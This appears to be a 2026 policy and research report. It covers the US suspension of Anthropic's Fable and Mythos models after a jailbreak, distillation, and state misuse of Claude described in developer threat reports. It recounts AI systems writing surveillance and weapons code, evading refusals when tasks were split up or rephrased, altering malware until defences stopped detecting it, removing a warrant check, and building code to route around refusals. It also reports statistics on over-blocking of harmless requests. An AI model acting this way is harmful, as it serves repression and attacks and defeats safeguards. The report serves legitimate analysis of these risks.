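On Thursday 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat that the callers would not describe.

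Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatening criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic could not comply by blocking only foreigners. It knew roughly where its users were but could not reliably check their nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Simon Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes a log from a script that had been sending Fable a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering just before 10 p.m.

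#### The government's reasons

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public explanation the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said that officials then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

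According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon but called a way of operating that weapon minor. Other officials complained that Anthropic had dismissed the warning instead of pausing access while it investigated. The earlier dispute over the telecoms company had already weakened their trust in Anthropic. One official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos should go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its defences.

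Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later defended the order before a committee of the House of Representatives. He denied that it had resulted from a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department, was responsible for that assessment.

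#### The company's reply

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. As it understood the report, the researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same task to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a narrow flaw, arguing that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases.

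The company denied having been careless before the launch. It said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the planned release several times and had heard no objection. According to another account, officials approved the release.

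Outside experts mostly sided with the company on the technical question. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

The evidence that this flaw was minor is strong. Anthropic had an interest in the result of its comparison, but it named the models it used, so others could repeat the test. The government has published nothing comparable, but its more general worry is harder to dismiss. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, and because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a universal jailbreak of Fable could give anyone with an account something close to Mythos. Even a narrow jailbreak shows how much depends on the classifiers, though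 it doesn't show that a universal one is about to be found.

Even so, banning foreigners was a strange way to address the flaw. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could still have exploited it, while Canadian hospitals and German banks would have lost access to the model.

#### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers he relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The bureau's regulations let it require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries,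 including China and Russia.

The law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Using a hosted model may not be an export at all. Export law can apply even within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, the law counts that as a "deemed export" to China. But the law requires a "release" of technology or source code, and as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to give the bureau power over remote access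 was still before Congress.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another argument the government could make, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the problem about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would fit a narrow order about certain kinds of answers better than Lutnick's order, which named whole models.

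Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

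#### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for organisations on a list attached to his letter, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access, but Fable stayed off. For a few days, a cabinet secretary decided which organisations could use a commercial product, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

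He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable became available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and its threat reports before publication. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

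Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add and how easily others could learn of it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion because small models could do the same thing. With an agreed scale, both sides would at least have had specific criteria to argue about on 12 June.

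Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) observes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The law firm contrasts this with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show models to the government up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow that scheme. Companies that saw a competitor lose its best products overnight are unlikely to regard the scheme as voluntary.

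### Distillation

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, is difficult to stop because someone copying a model can use the service much as an honest customer does. Requests to explain a proof or repair a program are harmless, as are the answers, but collecting millions of answers to train a competing model does harm. Classifiers that look for dangerous requests won't flag these, so the developer has to rely on monitoring for unusual patterns across accounts.

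Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, or about 1.6 million a day if they were spread over the full three months. Anthropic is an interested party, and it controls the account records an outsider would need to check the figure. Even an accurate count would not show how much a model trained on the exchanges improved, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may teach a model more than millions of repetitive ones.

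Amodei has said that he does not see distillation as a serious commercial threat. According to a Russian-language report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), he worries more that the student model lacks the teacher model's safeguards.

Safeguards on the teacher model limit this danger somewhat. A student model can learn only from the answers its makers receive, and Fable doesn't answer requests to write exploits. A student trained on Fable's answers would still gain good general programming ability, which is also useful for hacking. It could learn much more from Mythos, which answers many of the requests that Fable blocks. This helps explain why the White House reacted so strongly to reports that a China-linked group had used Mythos. A vetted tier makes distillation easier to police because it has fewer accounts and the developer knows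 who holds them.

Developers are also working on technical defences. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic claimed its strongest protections yet against distillation when it released the two models in November. Any such defence has to distinguish someone copying the model from a business that sends millions of requests because it has built a product on Claude. If the developer sets its limits too tightly, it loses some of its best customers.

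Distillation may also affect the legal argument about exports, because the Commerce Department could say that hosted access releases a model if a determined user can reconstruct part of it from its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing. Programmers write software as readable source code and then convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. If the possibility of slow reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

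### What access control costs

#### Honest users

Anthropic admits that the classifier it trained to satisfy the government flags more harmless requests during routine programming. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. If that is right, and if users were making similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks. A university laboratory can apply for verification, but a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to show the required credentials.

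Blocking defenders also weakens security, because a company that can't use the best model to find holes in its own software leaves them open for longer. A restriction therefore makes people safer only if it hinders attackers more than defenders. Giving vetted users a stronger model achieves this better than giving everyone a weaker one, provided that vetting admits defenders quickly and in enough countries. The June order did badly because it took the tool away from vetted defenders while attackers kept whatever other models they were using.

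Rules based on nationality create extra work for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to work out which of their foreign employees and contractors could access the two models, including indirectly. A sales tool or programming assistant may send requests to Claude without its users knowing. To comply, an employer might have had to check its staff's nationalities before letting them use ordinary office software.

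#### Privacy

Every layer works better when the developer knows more about its users. But the 30 days of stored conversations could include trade secrets, medical questions and unpublished research, and almost all the conversations will belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy hurts it with customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company also introduced new privacy protections for businesses when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

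Collecting users' nationalities would have spared American users the June shutdown, but it would also have given a private company a record linking each user's nationality to their questions. People who have fled a government that pursues its critics abroad have good reason to fear such a record, because a thief or a corrupt employee could sell it.

#### Private companies and foreign policy

Refusing a customer is normally a business decision, but with models like Mythos it resembles foreign policy. When Anthropic admits one country's phone company and removes another's, it affects which country's networks get repaired before attackers find the holes. Nobody elected Anthropic to make that decision, and a rejected applicant has no court to appeal to. The company also has commercial reasons to favour large customers and exclude competitors, even if it never acts on them. Some people welcomed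 its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, but the same power over access would let a less scrupulous company help a foreign government carry out such surveillance.

Governments have some advantages over companies as gatekeepers. They answer to voters, and they have better intelligence about hidden ownership than any company can get, which may have mattered in the case of SK Telecom. They can also apply one rule to every developer in the country, so a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one.

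But June showed how a government can misuse or mishandle the role. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI likewise says in Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that this kind of approval should not become the long-term default. OpenAI and Anthropic have a financial interest in fewer restrictions. Yet Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if Congress sets up a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told another member that he did not think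 more regulation "equates to more national security".

The best argument for Kessler's approach is speed. If someone published a universal jailbreak for a model like Fable, officials might have only hours to act, and a public consultation would come too late. But the need for speed justifies only a short emergency power. Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for a few days on its own judgement, then require the department to publish its evidence and defend it at a hearing before extending the order. Under that rule, the government would probably have had to explain by mid-June why Fable was more dangerous than the small models that could do the same thing.

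## How states and armed groups have misused AI so far

Most of what outsiders know about governments misusing AI comes from threat reports, in which a developer's investigators describe accounts they have closed and say who they think was using them. The investigators can usually read the requests, trace the connections and look for links between accounts. Users sometimes reveal who they are. Iranian propaganda officials, for example, registered with foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but then named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude.

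Anthropic published the fullest of these reports in September 2026, covering operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company banned accounts in every case, but the bans were much less effective against users who had already finished their software or could switch to another model.

### Missile software in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance and control software for three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic says the group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The members already had hardware and knew how to use it, and they used Claude in place of the software engineers they would otherwise have needed.

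Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The group's test of the guided rocket apparently failed, since members came back to Claude within hours to find out why, and Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon in the field. The ban cut the group off from Claude, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

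Anthropic did not say who these people were. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen and are the obvious suspects. Hazam al-Assad, a member of their political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources to develop weapons, because their forces had modern production capabilities of their own. Even if those capabilities meant the Houthis did not need Claude, some of their engineers could still have used it to work faster.

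Trevor Ball, an analyst at Armament Research Services, told AP that the Houthis might well be asking Claude about hypersonic missiles but were far from able to build them. He thought they probably wanted to depend less on Iranian shipments. If he is right, the guided rocket deserves the most attention because it is the only one of the three that the group is known to have tested.

Some later coverage treated the identification as settled. UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles*, which relays other media, names the Houthis without qualification. It also says that strikes on Riyadh's airport in October 2026 reportedly killed 14 people, and that nobody has established whether Claude played any part in them.

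### Surveillance at home: Mali and Iran

Claude did most of the engineering on the Malian surveillance platform. The finished system can compile a dossier on any phone number, recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who use encryption. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check that would have preceded each dossier. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case.

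The ban ended only the consultant's design work with Claude. Mali's intelligence service will presumably need repairs and new features, and will have to get them elsewhere. This inconveniences the service but does little to help the people it is watching now.

Anthropic has high confidence that the two Iranian units that held 16 accounts belonged to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. It also had Claude build a new interface for Arman, a case-management system that probably belongs to the government. A person's file in Arman lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action".

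The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering. One of its products was a browser add-on, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users.

Claude refused when the units asked openly for profiles of people or for propaganda, but it often helped when they asked for software to do the profiling. Another Iranian user was building spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's plainly malicious requests, but here too it refused less consistently once the work was broken into small tasks. Refusals depend on how a request looks, and a request to build an interface for a surveillance database looks much like a request to build one for any other database.

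Some of the Iranian work was aimed abroad. One user compiled targeting handbooks on American naval forces in the region from public sources, such as satellite imagery and the names in captions to military photographs. The same user also designed parts of a surveillance system for the Iranian state that combined number-plate recognition with mobile phone tracking. Claude gathered and organised naval material that was already public, which clerks at an intelligence service could have done more slowly.

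### Chinese agencies, contractors and weapons researchers

More of Anthropic's state-linked cases involve China than any other country. The table lists six of them.

| What the user was doing | Who Anthropic thinks it was | What Claude contributed | What Claude refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | A contractor for state security (low confidence) | Messages in Syrian Arabic, live translation, profiles of vulnerable people | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale |
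| Compiling files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | An operation aligned with the government | Summaries and dossiers that listed points of leverage | Nothing reported |
| Watching petitioners and dissidents | Users linked to city police and state security | Daily reports, and a list of ten citizens to "control" | The first request for a weekly report |
| Briefing officials on critics and foreign news | A contractor for government clients (medium confidence) | Briefings based on 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Nothing reported |
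| Planning attacks on air defences | A military researcher with links to an army academy | Software that ranked targets, including 12 in Taiwan | Nothing reported |
| Proposing an anti-torpedo system | Someone connected with a defence manufacturer | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software | Nothing reported |

The user in the first case spoke no Arabic but kept up a recruitment effort for several days. The user looked for Uyghur targets who still had family in Xinjiang, the region of western China that this mostly Muslim people comes from. Only the Chinese security services could use those relatives as leverage, which suggests that the client was a state, although Anthropic has low confidence about exactly who did the work.

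A refusal can be easy to get around. In the case of the ten citizens on the "control" list, Claude declined to produce the report, but after the user rephrased the request, it named the people and sorted them into categories such as close monitoring and coercive questioning. In a related case, a state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau met no refusals over many sessions and wrote up its method as a manual for colleagues.

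Anthropic banned the accounts in all six cases. It doesn't report whether the agencies then switched to Chinese models, though they could easily have done this. The air-defence researcher was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

State involvement is much less clear in a hacking operation that Anthropic traced to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. They targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries, and used Claude to search for software flaws while they were away from their desks. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Their system gathered material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. They may have been working for the state, hoping to work for it,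 or selling to whoever would pay.

### Russian espionage and drones

The Russian espionage case is the strongest evidence that AI can help a capable state service. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the user to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took mail from at least eight of them and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

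Claude carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, Claude altered the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have long slowed spies down by identifying their tools, which forced the spies to spend time building new ones. Anthropic thinks AI could now, "at least in theory", let capable attackers rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond.

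Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either. Its ban took a useful assistant away from Midnight Blizzard, but the group was hacking governments years before it had AI models. Russia also still has the stolen drone designs.

A smaller Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and detonate without a person's approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judged that the team members were freelancers, not a state body, and could not verify their claim to have Defence Ministry money. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team had done only ordinary freelance work, so checking the customers' usual business would have found very little.

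A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchase documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager told a superior in writing that this was a way around European trade controls. This misuse was even harder to spot, because each request on its own was one any purchasing department might make.

Publishing details of such cases can help others identify the people involved. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that The Insider, an investigative news site, used Anthropic's findings to name three alleged Russian perpetrators. Identifying perpetrators matters for any later punishment, which an account ban does not provide.

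### Biological research of unclear purpose

The five biological cases are the hardest to classify. Anthropic withholds the countries, institutions and most of the organisms involved, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It notes that scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

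Anthropic's classifier blocked all the requests connected with the chikungunya grant application. When the reseller platform behind them returned after its ban, its developers changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, reasonably concludes that one company's safety rules offer only limited protection.

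Access controls did better in a case involving bird flu. A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve still exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals, but classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

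The other three researchers met little resistance:

- One customer of a reseller had Opus 5, a far stronger model, draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- Another researcher built a database of venom toxins, with the declared aim of finding painkillers. The work was part of a state-supported programme.
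- The last redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The toxin work went ahead largely because the classifier is designed to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned both of them for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it did not need to decide whether their science was dangerous. It probably could not have decided that from the conversations alone.

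These cases are better evidence of evasion than of weapons programmes. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Covert propaganda

States also used Claude to make propaganda look like independent opinion. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The campaign used about 300 fake social media accounts and the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Claude also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and neither speech was to mention the Emirates. The Emirates are a close American partner and are not generally considered a rogue state.

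In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce daily content for a radio station that promoted Russia and attacked France. Anthropic ties this person to an influence organisation under Russia's foreign intelligence service. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the user turned to anonymous sources instead.

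Anthropic rates the reach of these campaigns on a six-category scale. The radio operation reached category four and the Emirati one category three. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. Producing propaganda with AI is easier than finding an audience for it, and the campaigns with the widest reach used radio and television outlets that already had audiences.

### How the earlier reports compare

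In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for translation, research, simple programming and drafting deceptive emails. The companies found that the models gave the groups only limited help beyond what existing tools offered.

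Google's study of how government-backed groups used its Gemini models, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), similarly found gains in productivity but no new kinds of attack. Iranian groups were the heaviest users. Chinese groups used Gemini to research targets and to work out what to do once inside a network. North Koreans used it to write job applications, as part of a scheme to take remote technology jobs at foreign companies under false names. Russian groups used it very little, perhaps because they had little interest in AI or preferred models that no American company could monitor.

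In November 2025, Anthropic published the first report of a largely automated state hacking campaign. It had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers had convinced Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. Claude also made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

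By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that every class of attacker it investigated worked in the same way, helped by software that anyone can download for free. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. The change since 2024 is too large for better detection alone to explain, although longer and more detailed reports probably exaggerate it somewhat.

### What developers' reports cannot show

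#### How common misuse is

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so nobody can use them to work out how often states misuse AI or which state does it most. The users it caught may also have been less careful than the ones it missed.

Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through it after the ban. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes a partial remedy that Anthropic opened to eligible customers on 23 November 2026, after private tests with a few companies. Automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, but only the customer's own security team can read the conversations it flags. This should help a bank catch a rogue employee or a thief using its account,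 but it will help much less if the customer is the wrongdoer.

Misuse can also be split across different developers' models, so that no one developer sees enough to recognise it. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who coordinated more than ten AI models in campaigns whose targets included government systems in Taiwan. Researchers at the security company Acronis documented the operation. It is unclear whether a state was behind it.

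#### Whether the accounts are accurate

Developers report on their own products, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its September report, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot*. That could bias the report in either direction, since stories about missile builders may frighten investors but also make the product look powerful and the company look alert.

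Outside evidence supports some of the cases. Microsoft described part of the Russian espionage operation in July 2026. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had written about the surveillance company S2T in 2023. Anthropic says that S2T, or someone acting for it, used Claude to profile people in Iran and the Gulf through an account that Anthropic banned in June 2026. Anthropic also published technical traces from many of the hacking cases so that other investigators could look for them. Critics had faulted it for not doing this in November 2025. Outsiders have nothing comparable to check for the biological cases.

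Developers also decide what counts as misuse. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told The Times of Israel that companies were making such judgements "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that the American military used Claude for planning and targeting support in its war against Iran. The September report treats an Iranian's use of Claude to track American warships as misuse but does not include the American operation. There may be good reasons to distinguish the two, but the report covers only violations of one company's rules, not the full range of ways states use AI to do harm.

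#### How much difference AI made

Measuring how much AI helped an operation requires knowing what the same people could have done without it. Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparison group. A figure such as 155,216 tweets measures how much work Claude did, but the Iranian unit might have found the same 39 accounts with older software. The closest example to a before-and-after comparison is the Chinese unit that monitored religious figures. Anthropic says the unit once needed many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

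Even that is a poor measure of harm, since more dossiers do not necessarily lead to more arrests. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. Anthropic concludes that greater autonomy makes attacks cheaper and more numerous but does not by itself make them more severe.

#### What happens on other models

When a government runs an open-weight model on its own computers, outside developers have no logs of its use to examine. Investigators then depend on mistakes or evidence left elsewhere. In February 2025 OpenAI found users who were improving a social media surveillance tool that they said was for Chinese security services. The tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI learned of it only because the users had asked ChatGPT for help with the code.

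Anthropic also saw requests from people who thought they were using Chinese models, because Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese AI companies, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, partly to collect answers for distillation. One customer, who probably had ties to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of one person's movements on footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Other customers were engineers building a case-management system for a city police force, including a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Another request exposed live passwords for a Russian government database. None of these users had chosen an American model or tried to get past its controls, and Anthropic would not have seen their requests if the two companies had answered them themselves.

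## The argument that states cannot be fully prevented

Anthropic could close accounts in Mali and Iran, but it could not take back the software that their users had already finished. A more general argument holds that outsiders can delay a determined government that wants to misuse AI but cannot stop it for good. It has four premises:

1. Any fixed level of AI ability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time.
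2. There are many routes to that ability, and a state needs only one.
3. States have money, patience, spies and legal authority over their own companies.
4. Only other states can enforce limits on a state, and their interests diverge.

### Falling costs

Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model with some dangerous ability. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* every year, it reaches $1 million after log(100) ÷ log(*f*) years.

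Estimates of *f* vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites about 3 for improvements in training methods, which is also the central estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) cites a study which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in computer vision halved every nine months.

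| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | Halving every nine months, in computer vision | 5 years |
| 3-fold | Central estimate of the same safety report | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | High end of the same safety report | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 1.1 years |

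Hardware is getting cheaper as methods improve, so the cost in dollars should fall faster than the table suggests. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example that includes both. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

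Even if training costs fall quickly, there can be years to prepare before private individuals can afford to train a powerful model, but there is less time before governments can. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning* considers GPT-4, assuming that it cost $100 million to train. If the cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to reach $1,000, which a private individual could pay. That is long enough to develop new antiviral drugs or rewrite liability law. A poor government that could spend $1 million would wait five years, and a rich one could pay the $100 million immediately. For most governments, the obstacle is getting the chips and skilled staff, and falling costs help with this mainly by reducing the number of chips they need.

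### Does the leader's advantage last?

A cheaper copy of an old model may be of little use if everyone else has a better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets those with the most computing power go further than before. The leaders therefore stay ahead and discover new abilities first, but others eventually catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling.

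Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, draws a related distinction between policy aims in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A "frontier target" concerns the most advanced models of the day, which always need enormous computing clusters. A "fixed-capability target" concerns one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, which gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. Chip controls can limit how many countries are able to build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

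Some state misuse requires only a sufficiently capable model, while some depends on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's. A government that wants to know which of its citizens criticise it needs a model good enough to read their messages. The citizens have no AI system defending them, so the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't protect them. In espionage against a well-defended foreign network, the defenders can use newer models to find and repair their weaknesses, so a spy with last year's model may fail against targets that would have been easy last year. Falling costs are therefore a strong reason to doubt that domestic repression can be prevented for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that attacks on defenders who keep up can be.

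Toner considers the objection that defenders can always use frontier models against attackers who have older ones. She thinks this will work in some cases but not reliably. Defenders have to install fixes as well as find them, and a hospital may run the same software for years.

### How far behind are published models?

A government can avoid the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model. The delay then depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best private ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly measure this lag.

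| Measurement | What the tests covered | Lag behind the best private models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 cyber tasks, graded from beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as private models released four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as a private model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no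 staff trying to stop the attack, so neither result shows how a model would perform against an alert defender.

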